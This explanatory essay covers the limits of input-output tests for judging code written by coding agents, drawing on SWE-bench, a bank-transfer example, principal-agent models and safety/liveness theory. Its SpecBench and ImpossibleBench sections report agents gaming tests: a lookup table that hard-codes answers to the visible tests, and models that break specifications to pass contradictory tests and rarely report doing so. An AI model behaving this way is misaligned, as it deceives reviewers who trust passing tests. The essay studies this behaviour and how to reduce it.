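# Requirements that input-output tests cannot express

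## What an input-output test says about a program

An input-output test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test for a square-root function might call it on 9 and look for 3. Developers collect these tests into a finite test suite, which a computer runs after each change to the program. They commonly treat passing every test as a sign that the change is safe to keep. Much of what people want from software goes beyond correct results on chosen inputs. A payment program must never create money, whatever the input. Fixing one feature must not affect the others. The code should also be secure, fast and cheap to run, and the next developer should be able to understand it. Input-output tests can capture some of these requirements only in part and others not at all.

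The gap matters more now that language models write code with little supervision. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it judges a task finished. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The software around the model sends it the task description, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running the test suite. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. An agent told to build a feature and make sure the tests pass might explore the code, edit it until it compiles, and keep editing until the tests pass. In February 2026, the same researchers estimated that 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had adopted coding agents, based on traces the agents leave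 in the projects.

The loop produces a patch, the set of edits that an agent or developer makes to existing code. A patch usually enters a shared project as a pull request, a request for the maintainers to review and merge it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes human developers inspecting, refining and integrating agents' pull requests. Agents tend to work in the background, so the reviewer may have seen none of the steps and has to decide from the finished edits and passing tests whether the code does the right thing.

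### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Researchers who compare agents face the same decision thousands of times, and they have mostly used tests to make it. The best-known benchmark of this sort is SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks built from 12 popular Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and has a known human solution, a pull request that resolved the issue, changed the project's test files and won the maintainers' approval. The researchers ran the tests in those files twice, once on the old code and once with the human fix in place. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second became the task's fail-to-pass tests, and those that passed both times became its pass-to-pass tests.

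An agent receives the text of the issue and the old code, but never sees the tests that will grade its patch. The grading program restores the old code, adds the test files, applies the patch and runs the tests. The issue counts as fixed if the fail-to-pass tests now pass, and the old behaviour counts as kept if the pass-to-pass tests still pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that because every test on both lists must pass, a partial fix and a fix that breaks something else receive the same verdict as no fix.

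The rule is strict, but it is only as informative as its tests, and few of them check whether the issue is fixed. The median task in SWE-bench has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same medians, one and 50, for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one fail-to-pass test. The issue reports that `kernS`, a function in the algebra library SymPy, crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test line calls `kernS` on that same text and compares the answer with the right formula, so a patch that special-cased that string would pass. The 93 developers who screened the tasks rated whether each task's tests would reject valid solutions. They could report tests that were too easy to satisfy only in a free-form box for other problems.

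The pass-to-pass tests also check less than their name suggests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took three agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's grading and ran each project's remaining tests on them. On average, 7.8 percent of the patches failed tests that the project's developers had already written.

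Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark partly because models had been trained on the solutions and partly because many tests rejected correct code. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Studies of agents' patches still draw heavily on the benchmark's 500 tasks.

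### Three tests for a transfer function

A smaller example makes the trouble easier to see. The function `transfer(from, to, amount)` moves money from one account to another. Its test suite has three tests, each of which starts with 100 in account A and 50 in account B:

1. Moving 30 from A to B leaves 70 in A and 80 in B.
2. Moving 0 from A to B leaves both balances as they were.
3. Moving 200 from A to B raises an error.

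The input here is the three arguments together with the balances beforehand, and the result is the balances afterwards or the error. All five of the following Python versions pass. (Python reserves the word `from`, so the parameters are `src` and `dst`. The table `balance` holds every account, which in the tests means A and B.)

```python
def transfer_negative(src, dst, amount):
    if amount > balance[src]:
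        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount

def check(src, amount):          # used by the other four
    if amount < 0 or amount > balance[src]:
        raise ValueError("invalid amount")

def transfer_self(src, dst, amount):
    check(src, amount)
    new_src = balance[src] - amount
    new_dst = balance[dst] + amount
    balance[src] = new_src
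    balance[dst] = new_dst

def transfer_rounding(src, dst, amount):
    check(src, amount)
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount
    for name in balance:
        balance[name] = round(balance[name])

def transfer_anyone(src, dst, amount):
    check(src, amount)
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount

def transfer_scan(src, dst, amount):
    check(src, amount)
    for name in balance:
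        if name == src:
            balance[name] -= amount
        if name == dst:
            balance[name] += amount
```

`transfer_negative` checks only that the amount is not too large. Since −30 is less than 100, a request to move −30 from A to B succeeds and takes 30 out of B. `transfer_self` calculates both new balances before it stores either. When A pays 30 to itself, the function computes 70 and 130, stores the 70, and then overwrites it with the 130, so A gains 30 that no other account loses.

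`transfer_rounding` ends by rounding every balance in the table to a whole number, so when A pays B, an account C holding 20.40 drops to 20. The tests miss this because they contain no account C and no fractions. `transfer_anyone` moves the money correctly between any two existing accounts but never checks who is calling, so any user who can reach the function can empty anyone's account. The other four functions lack that check as well. `transfer_scan` produces the same balances by walking through the whole table, so every payment visits ten million entries if there are ten million accounts, though the delay is unnoticeable with two.

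### The passing set

These five functions all belong to the passing set of the suite, which is the set of all programs that pass a given test suite, whether or not they do what anyone wanted. If a suite *T* consists of the inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with the expected results *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, then

*P*(*T*) = { *p* : *p*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n* }.

The definition includes no other inputs, so a program in the set may do anything on them. A finite suite therefore leaves the passing set infinite. Suppose a correct `transfer` is changed to credit the recipient twice whenever the amount equals *k*, where *k* is a positive whole number other than 30 and 200. The changed program is wrong but passes all three tests. Each of the infinitely many choices of *k* gives a program that fails on a different amount. A fourth test that moves 45 excludes only the program with *k* = 45. Further tests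 can only shrink the passing set, but no finite number of them shrinks it to the correct programs alone. A machine that stores amounts in 64 bits can represent only about 18 billion billion of them, but that is still too many to test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) accordingly treats a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness that more tests can refute but not certify.

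The argument establishes that wrong programs always remain in the set, but not how often a real patch is one of them, and nobody would write the double-crediting function by accident. To measure how often this happens, Ma and colleagues gave the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0 percent of them. They then had other language models write new tests for each passing patch, looking for one that the human fix would pass and the agent's patch would fail. Only 58.2 percent of the tasks still had a passing patch after this search, so it overturned nearly a third of the patches that had passed the hidden tests.

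That figure probably overstates the number of wrong patches, because two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable. Wang and colleagues ran a similar search on their three older agents and then inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand. They were certain that 28.6 percent of these were wrong, and extrapolated that about 11 percent of all the passing patches were wrong. The 11 percent estimate is more cautious, but it rests on a small sample and on agents that newer ones have since surpassed. Either figure is too high for a reviewer to treat a pass as proof that a patch is correct, especially when an agent edits until the tests pass and may stop at the first patch that does.

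### Three senses of "cannot express"

The claim that tests cannot express a requirement can mean that the requirement has no input-output form. Speed is one such requirement. `transfer_scan` is slow but produces the right balances for every payment between existing accounts, so comparing balances after such payments can never distinguish it from a fast version. Telling them apart requires measuring something else, such as elapsed time or the number of entries read. Readability also has no input-output form, and neither does a liveness property such as "every transfer request is eventually answered", because any unfinished run could still satisfy it.

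Ma and colleagues tried to write formal specifications, mathematical statements of what a function must compute, for 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger patches. They could not write one for 22 of the tasks because the requested change did not affect any computed value. Sixteen of these tasks moved or renamed code, and the other six changed how callers invoke a function, how the program stores its data internally, or some effect outside the values it computes. The projects had automated tests for these changes, but the tests checked something other than a computed value. One checked only that importing a piece of code from its new location no longer caused an error. A requirement that cannot be stated in terms of inputs and outputs may therefore still be easy to check by machine.

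The complaint can also mean that the requirement would take unboundedly many input-output tests to express. "No transfer changes the total amount of money" is a universal requirement, one that must hold for every permitted input or every run. A test can check any single instance, for example by transferring 30 from A to B, adding up the balances and comparing the sum with 150. But the requirement covers every pair of accounts, amount and set of starting balances, so a finite suite can only check a sample of these cases.

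Often, though, people say that the tests could not catch a fault when one more test, which nobody wrote, would have caught it. A test that pays 30 from A to A and expects 100 exposes the fault in `transfer_self`. `transfer_anyone` also has a fault of this kind, which is easy to miss. If the receiving account does not exist, the function takes the money from the sender before the next line fails. A test that misspells the receiving account's name would expose this.

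Wang and colleagues examined an agent's patch to SymPy that shows the same thing in working software. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although both coordinates are real. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and the tests passed, but SymPy now also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. A single test that creates such a point and expects an error distinguishes the agent's patch from the human fix.

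Missing tests of this sort are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, lists low-coverage tests that let incomplete fixes pass as one of the benchmark's four main defects. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes coverage gaps, where the tests never run the code that the patch affects, from semantic blind spots, where they run it but accept superficially correct behaviour. The project generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified to address both. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing submissions, about a fifth. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the researchers had to revise or remove tests from the first extra batch because they were tied to particular behaviour of the human fix.

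A test is missing when nobody thought of a case that an input-output test could have expressed in a line or two. A single fault can illustrate both a missing test and a requirement that no suite can fully check. One test with an amount of −30 catches `transfer_negative`, but the requirement is that the function reject every negative amount, and a version that rejects −30 and accepts −31 would pass that test. Likewise, one well-chosen test reveals the altered account C and another reveals the unchecked caller, but the requirements cover all accounts and all callers. Adding the missing test is worth doing, but it addresses only the fault that somebody has just thought of.

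The requirements that a suite like this one leaves open are of eight kinds, given here in the order of their treatment:

- **Universal requirements.** No transfer, between any accounts and for any amount, creates or destroys money.
- **Frame conditions**, statements of what an operation must leave unchanged. A payment from A to B leaves C alone.
- **Limits on the agent's own work.** An agent that repairs `transfer` does not also rewrite the login page or delete a file.
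- **Correct behaviour under every timing.** Two payments out of A at the same moment cannot spend the same money twice.
- **Security.** Only people with authority over an account can move money out of it.
- **Speed and resource use.** The time for one payment does not grow in step with the number of accounts.
- **Maintainability**, meaning how easily later developers or agents can understand, change and extend the code. Adding a second currency should not require a rewrite.
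- **Tacit norms**, standards of good engineering that reviewers apply but nobody wrote into the task or its tests. A reviewer may expect `transfer` to reuse the project's existing account-lookup function, for example, and turn down a patch that duplicates it.

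## Why aiming at passing tests leaves an agent free to break other requirements

Test results steer an agent's work in two ways. During training, developers often reward a model for code that passes tests, which makes similar code more likely in future. On the job, the agent keeps editing until the tests pass, and some systems have it write many candidate programs and keep the one with the best result. In both cases the natural score for a program *p* is the share of the suite's *n* tests that it passes:

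*R*(*p*) = (number of tests that *p* passes) / *n*.

Every program in the passing set scores 1, but some of these programs may break a requirement that others meet, such as that a payment should not take longer when the bank has more accounts. `transfer_scan` breaks this requirement and a version that goes straight to the two accounts meets it, yet both score 1. An agent that pursues only the score therefore has no reason to write the faster version. Training on the score alone does not favor the faster version either, because it reinforces whichever version the model happened to produce.

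Factors other than the score then determine which program the agent delivers. Models learn from enormous amounts of human code, and programmers rarely go through a whole table to update two entries, so a model probably won't either (the section on unwritten norms discusses how far such habits reach). The wording of the task also matters, since mentioning ten million accounts makes a fast lookup more likely. An agent that stops at its first passing version will tend to deliver one that took few steps to write. These factors may well lead to good code, but the score is 1 even if they don't.

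### Free to break a requirement, or pushed to break it

An agent is free to break a requirement when keeping it and breaking it earn the same score for the same effort. If keeping the requirement lowers the score or takes more effort, the agent has an incentive to break it. With `transfer_scan`, the agent is free to break the requirement but has no incentive to, since the fast version is also the shorter one.

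Authorisation is different because adding the check lowers the score. The three tests from the previous section call `transfer` with two accounts and an amount, and no user is logged in. A version that refuses anonymous callers fails the first two, so an agent that wants a full score must leave the check out or find a way around it. The problem is milder for two simultaneous payments. A lock that makes the second payment wait would fail none of the tests, but it takes extra code and thought without raising the score.

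Economists described this difference long before coding agents existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure only some parts of an employee's job. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued for a fixed salary because they feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

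In the model, a worker splits effort between an unmeasured part of the job, *t*₁, and a measured part, *t*₂. A building contractor, for instance, can pay attention to detail or finish on time, and the homeowner can put only the finishing date into a contract. The wage is a fixed sum plus α times the measured result. Three assumptions do most of the work:

- The worker's cost depends only on total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂, so an hour spent on one part is an hour lost to the other.
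- People are content to work up to some limit without a bonus.
- The job is worth nothing to the employer if the unmeasured part gets no attention at all.

With a fixed wage (α = 0), the worker puts in the comfortable amount of effort and is indifferent to how it is divided. The worker is therefore willing to divide it as the employer asks, but is also free to neglect the unmeasured part. With any positive α, an hour on the measured part pays more than an hour on the unmeasured part, so effort on the unmeasured part, *t*₁, drops to zero. The best contract therefore contains no bonus.

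The drop all the way to zero depends on the first assumption. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that help each other, where effort on one makes the other easier. This strengthens the case for rewarding the measured task. In programming, clear code can help an agent pass the next test, but an authorisation check that blocks the tests makes them fail.

### A model with an incomplete objective

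*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats choosing rewards for AI as closely related to the employer's problem, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the argument to a machine that optimises an incomplete objective. In the 2021 paper's model, a person values *L* attributes and always prefers more of each. The machine's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and increases with each one it includes. A shared constraint limits how much of all the attributes is possible at once, and each attribute has a minimum level.

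Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an unmentioned attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is a disaster. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of value the person names, optimisation eventually leaves them below it if some unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum.

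Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes, whose squares may sum to at most 100. The same arithmetic works with two. Let *x* be the quality that the tests measure and *y* the ease of changing the code later, which they do not. The user values *x* + *y*, the constraint is *x*² + *y*² ≤ 100, and neither can fall below zero. A machine that maximises *x* could pass through these states:

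| State | *x* (tested) | *y* (untested) | *x*² + *y*² | Value to the user, *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 9 | 85 | 11 |
| Early | 6 | 8 | 100 | 14 |
| Later | 8 | 6 | 100 | 14 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

At first the machine uses spare capacity, and both the score and the user's value rise. The user's value peaks at about 14.1, where *x* and *y* are both about 7.1. Beyond that point, each further increase in *x* lowers the user's value. By the end, the score is five times what it was at the start, but the user is worse off.

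Unlike this objective, a test suite's score stops at 100 percent. Suppose a program passes every test once *x* reaches 6. With *x* at 6, *y* can be anything from 0 to 8 without changing the score, so the user can get a value anywhere from 6 to 14. As in the indifference argument, the score gives the agent no reason to prefer a higher or lower *y*. The agent does have a reason to lower *y* if it also saves effort. If *x*² + *y*² measures the effort of writing a program from scratch, the full-score program that takes the least effort has *x* = 6 and *y* = 0. A more demanding suite can also force *y* down. If passing takes *x* = 9, the constraint limits *y* to at most 4.4.

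One remedy in the model is to require the machine to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that each gain in its objective is a real gain for the user. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to arrange when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. They also show that a person who keeps revising the objective, roughly as a developer does by reviewing each patch before asking for the next, can do better than one who sets it once.

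Neither model predicts how much a real agent will neglect, so experiments have to measure it. Software often has no fixed trade-off between speed and readability, because a better design can improve both, and an agent usually stops long before it reaches any theoretical limit.

### SpecBench: visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 programming tasks to measure how far an agent's test results overstate its work. In the researchers' reference solutions, the tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite, which it can run as often as it likes. Each visible test exercises one feature. A hidden suite combines the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows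 and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. These combinations are already part of the specification, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test,

where *s*_val is the share of visible tests passed and *s*_test the share of hidden ones. A program that passes every visible test and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

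Across roughly 2,000 runs with three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), nearly all the visible scores were close to perfect, while the hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task. The paper's abstract gives the growth as 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points, as the growth in the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. However, code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

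More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden tests. Even the strongest models, which dated from early 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap. Newer models may do better, but if a reviewer switches to a smaller model to save money, the visible tests are unlikely to show the drop in hidden-test performance.

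Longer search did not reliably close the gap either. The researchers placed each agent inside a program that called it repeatedly to improve earlier versions. One program explored many branches, another refined a single version step by step, and a third did the same but kept the best version so far. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and with the first two methods it rose late in the search. An earlier study by the same group, which the paper reprints, had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. After 10 steps, 26.4 percent of the tasks showed a gain in the isolated speed test but none in the training runs that the programs were meant to accelerate, and this share rose to 57.8 percent after 100 steps.

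A search guided by test scores can select the wrong program. In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. At one point it had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed answers worked out in advance with an existing compiler. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because its visible score was higher, so the indifference argument, which concerns programs with tied scores, does not cover this case.

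### Whether every gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking usually means raising a score by means that defeat its purpose, as the lookup table does. But most of the gaps have a more ordinary cause. When the researchers inspected the generated programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had written each feature as separate code that could not share information with the other features. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues say that its agent was not deliberately hacking.

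An honest programmer of modest skill would also leave a gap, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. The finding on capability fits this explanation, since one might expect stronger models to have larger gaps if the gaps came mainly from cunning. A compiler that does not work at all also has a gap of zero, because it fails both suites equally. So Δ measures how much the visible score overstates the hidden one, but it is not enough on its own to tell a trick from unfinished work.

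Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 C programs as its target. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests for the compiler task and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so nothing in it rewarded a compiler for rejecting invalid ones. "Reward hacking" is a poor name for this, because the agent was free to ignore invalid input.

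The cause makes little difference to a reviewer deciding whether to merge, because the code is wrong either way, but it affects what to do next. An agent that lacked a signal may need another test or a clearer instruction, while one that lacked the ability may need a smaller task.

Researchers isolate deliberate exploitation by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered existing tests to contradict the written specification, so any solution that passes them breaks the specification. Such experiments have shown that many models will break a specification to pass its tests. The rates differ greatly between models, and a single sentence of instruction can change them. In the original study, GPT-5 broke the specification on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed.

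Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models small Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65 percent of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. The cheating was rarely an honest mistake, since in 97 percent of these runs the model recognised the conflict in its reasoning. Only 30 percent of the final reports explained it clearly.

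The instructions were part of the cause, because they required the agent to follow the specification but also counted the task as accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti then added an instruction to give the specification priority, leave any test that contradicts it failing, and report that test. The agent did not cheat in any of the 280 further runs.

A model's cheating rate on one set of tasks is also a weak guide to its rate on another. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude models on impossible programming puzzles from ImpossibleBench and found cheating on 21.7 percent of attempts by Sonnet 5.5, 2.8 percent by Opus 5.5 and 1.7 percent by Haiku 5.5. Sonnet cheated only on the puzzles with one changed value, where its rate was 43 percent, although Ozer and Nti found no cheating by the same model. Here too, adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to special-case the tests cut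 its cheating on 60 puzzles from 22 cases to one.

### What adding tests achieves

If a suite leaves an agent too free, the obvious response is to add tests. Adding a suite *T*′ to a suite *T* leaves only the programs that pass both:

*P*(*T* ∪ *T*′) = *P*(*T*) ∩ *P*(*T*′).

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) regraded agents' patches that had already passed the tests in two subsets of SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and the 300-task SWE-bench Lite. A language model wrote extra tests, which the researchers ran on both the human fix for each task and the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers inspected the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

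One task was to add handling of missing data to `PolyFit`, a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. The original test removed values from both *x* and *y*, and an agent from IBM passed it with code that dropped the missing values from each list separately. The extra test removed values from *x* alone, so the agent's code produced lists of different lengths and stopped with an error.

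Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with tests as weak as this, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified, despite its human screening. On those 26 tasks the new tests rejected 92 of 584 patches that had passed, and on the 23 weak tasks in SWE-bench Lite they rejected 170 of 599. (Some tasks belong to both subsets.) The paper's headline figure of 345 wrong patches is larger because the researchers also repaired the program that reads the test logs, which had misread the names of some tests and counted some failing patches as passes. The patches caught by that repair don't show what adding tests achieves.

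The corrections changed 18 of 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one. The best agent on Verified fell from 55 to 53.6 percent, level with the agent that had been second. Those agents date from 2024. Frontier models now solve about 99 percent of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark, and the best system fails four. When almost every patch passes, we can learn little from the score about which agent writes better code, and nothing about which of the passing programs is better.

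Yu and colleagues did not find every weak test. Their method needs at least one passing patch to compare with the human fix, so it cannot examine a task that no agent has solved. Some weaknesses are also hard to see from the issue alone. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which the tests check the output of a function called `escape()` but never run `urlize()`, a function further along that also needs a change. A patch that fixes only `escape()` therefore passes. Extra tests can also be tied to details of the human fix, as some in the first *SWE-ABS* batch were. For this reason, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends judging a strengthened suite both by the wrong patches it rejects and by the valid alternatives it still accepts.

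Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they let the agent see tests of combined features. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, which the researchers attribute to conflicting demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks the gap barely changed.

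Adding a test makes the score depend on one more case, which can be enough for the agent to get that case right if it has the skill. The agent is still as free as before to fail any case the larger suite omits, and to break requirements such as speed and readability that input-output tests cannot express.

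## Deciding what kind of requirement it is

More input-output tests won't help with a requirement that such tests cannot express. Before choosing another check, a reviewer needs to know what evidence would show the requirement broken. Four questions sort most cases:

1. Can one finite run show the requirement broken? A run in which an account reaches −30 breaks "no balance is ever negative". This is a safety property, and a test can catch a breach.
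2. Could every unfinished run still come to satisfy it? However long a transfer request has waited, its answer may still arrive. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and no test can catch a breach.
3. Does judging it take a comparison of several runs? To find out whether an error message gives away a balance, someone has to see what the message would have been with a different balance. This is a hyperproperty, and a check needs at least two runs.
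4. Is it about the code's text and not its runs? Readability is, so somebody or some tool has to read the code.

"Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to harm. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). He took both from Petri nets, a notation for modelling concurrent systems.

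### Traces, safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A state is a snapshot of everything that matters, such as the balances and the next line to execute. This sequence is the run's trace. If the program stops, its last state repeats for ever. When a correct `transfer` moves 30 from A to B, the balances go through

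(100, 50) → (70, 50) → (70, 80) → (70, 80) → …

A property is a set of traces, and a program satisfies it if every trace the program can produce is in the set. Thinking in traces shows that the requirement "the total is always 150" is badly worded, because a correct program breaks it in the middle state, where the two balances add up to 120. The requirement should be that the total is 150 whenever no transfer is under way.

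Let *Fin* be the set of finite sequences of states and *Inf* the set of infinite ones. For a trace σ, let σᵢ be its first *i* states, and let σᵢβ be those states followed by the sequence β. Then *P* is a safety property if

(∀σ ∈ *Inf*) ( σ ∉ *P* ⇒ (∃*i* ≥ 0)(∀β ∈ *Inf*) σᵢβ ∉ *P* ).

In words, if a trace breaks *P*, it does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. *P* is a liveness property if

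(∀α ∈ *Fin*)(∃β ∈ *Inf*) αβ ∈ *P*.

In words, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies *P*, so it is never too late.

A small change in wording can move a requirement between safety and liveness. If A's balance falls to −30 and a deposit repays the overdraft the next day, the run violates the safety property "no balance is ever negative", and the deposit cannot undo that. The same run satisfies the liveness property "every overdraft is eventually repaid". Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety include serving requests in order of arrival and never stopping with a wrong result, and their examples of liveness include eventually stopping. The only property in both classes is the one that every trace satisfies.

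### Splitting a mixed requirement

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, a wrong answer immediately violates "every valid request eventually gets a correct answer", but a missing answer never proves a violation. This requirement combines the safety property "no request gets a wrong answer" with the liveness property "every valid request eventually gets an answer". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

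Their proof uses topology, but Lamport's description of the safety part in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) allows a simpler argument. In his example, the property *P* is that a counter starts at zero, keeps going up by one, and eventually stops.

1. Build the safety part, *C*. A trace is in *C* if each of its finite beginnings has some continuation in *P*. For the counter, *C* contains all of *P* and also the traces that count for ever, since at any point the counter could still stop.
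2. *C* is a safety property. A trace outside *C* has a finite beginning with no continuation in *P*. Every other trace that starts the same way is outside *C* for the same reason, so the breach is permanent from that point.
3. Build the liveness part, *L*, by taking all traces and removing those that are in *C* but not in *P*. For the counter, this removes only the traces that count for ever.
4. *L* is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning. If it has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it has none, all its continuations are outside *C*, and *L* contains everything outside *C*. Either way, some continuation is in *L*.
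5. The traces in both *C* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. A trace in *P* is in *C*, because the trace itself continues each of its beginnings, and step 3 did not remove it from *L*. A trace that is in *C* but not in *P* is missing from *L*.

*C* is the useful part for testing. If a finite run refutes *P*, none of its continuations are in *P*, so it also refutes *C*. *C* therefore contains everything about the requirement that a single finite run could refute, and *L* needs some other kind of check.

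A careless split loses this advantage. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two possible states, *a* and *b*. For example, "no balance is ever negative" is equivalent to the combination of "either no balance is ever negative or the program eventually stays in *a* forever" and the same statement with *b* in place of *a*. This works because no run can stay forever in both states. A single overdraft refutes the original requirement, but no finite run can refute either of the two statements alone. It is therefore better to separate out everything that must never happen before writing down what must eventually happen.

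### What tests can settle

One run that creates money refutes the requirement "no transfer creates money", but runs that don't create money never establish it, and generating inputs at random only adds more runs. A finite run cannot refute a liveness requirement such as "the program eventually stops on every input", because a program still running after an hour might finish in the next minute. A run that stops confirms the requirement only for that input.

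Reasoning about the code can establish more than running it. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) connects each class with its own kind of proof. A safety proof relies on a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof typically relies on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever. In `transfer_scan`, that quantity is the number of accounts left to visit, which starts at ten million and drops by one on each pass through the loop, so the loop must end, however slow it is. An agent that writes a loop to retry a payment until it succeeds should be able to name a similar quantity, such as the number of attempts left. If there is none, the loop may never end, and tests in which the first attempt succeeds will not reveal the problem.

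Lamport observes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. A version of `transfer` that refuses every request never creates money, overdraws an account or lets a stranger make a payment. An agent given only a list of things that must not happen could satisfy the whole list this way. This version would fail the ordinary test that moves 30 from A to B, so input-output tests remain useful alongside the more general checks.

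The same limit affects software that supervises agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes an architecture in which a supervising agent checks every change of state against global rules. This is enough to enforce safety properties, because the supervisor can block a bad step. Blocking steps cannot ensure that an answer eventually arrives, however, and the paper leaves liveness properties to a sequel.

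### What a timeout changes

Testers deal with liveness by setting a time limit. They test "every request eventually gets an answer" as "every request gets an answer within 5 seconds". *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) points out that an eventual response is a classical liveness property, but a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. If the state includes a clock, the breach shows at a definite moment, when the clock reaches 5 seconds without an answer.

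The new requirement is stronger than the old one, because every run that answers within 5 seconds answers eventually, but the reverse is false. Suppose `transfer_scan` spends 0.6 microseconds on each account. With ten million accounts it returns the right balances after 6 seconds, so it satisfies the original requirement. A test with a 5-second limit stops it after about 8.3 million accounts and reports a failure, and the tester cannot tell this slow run from one that would never have finished. The run would pass with a 10-second limit, but the same code would fail once the bank had twenty million accounts.

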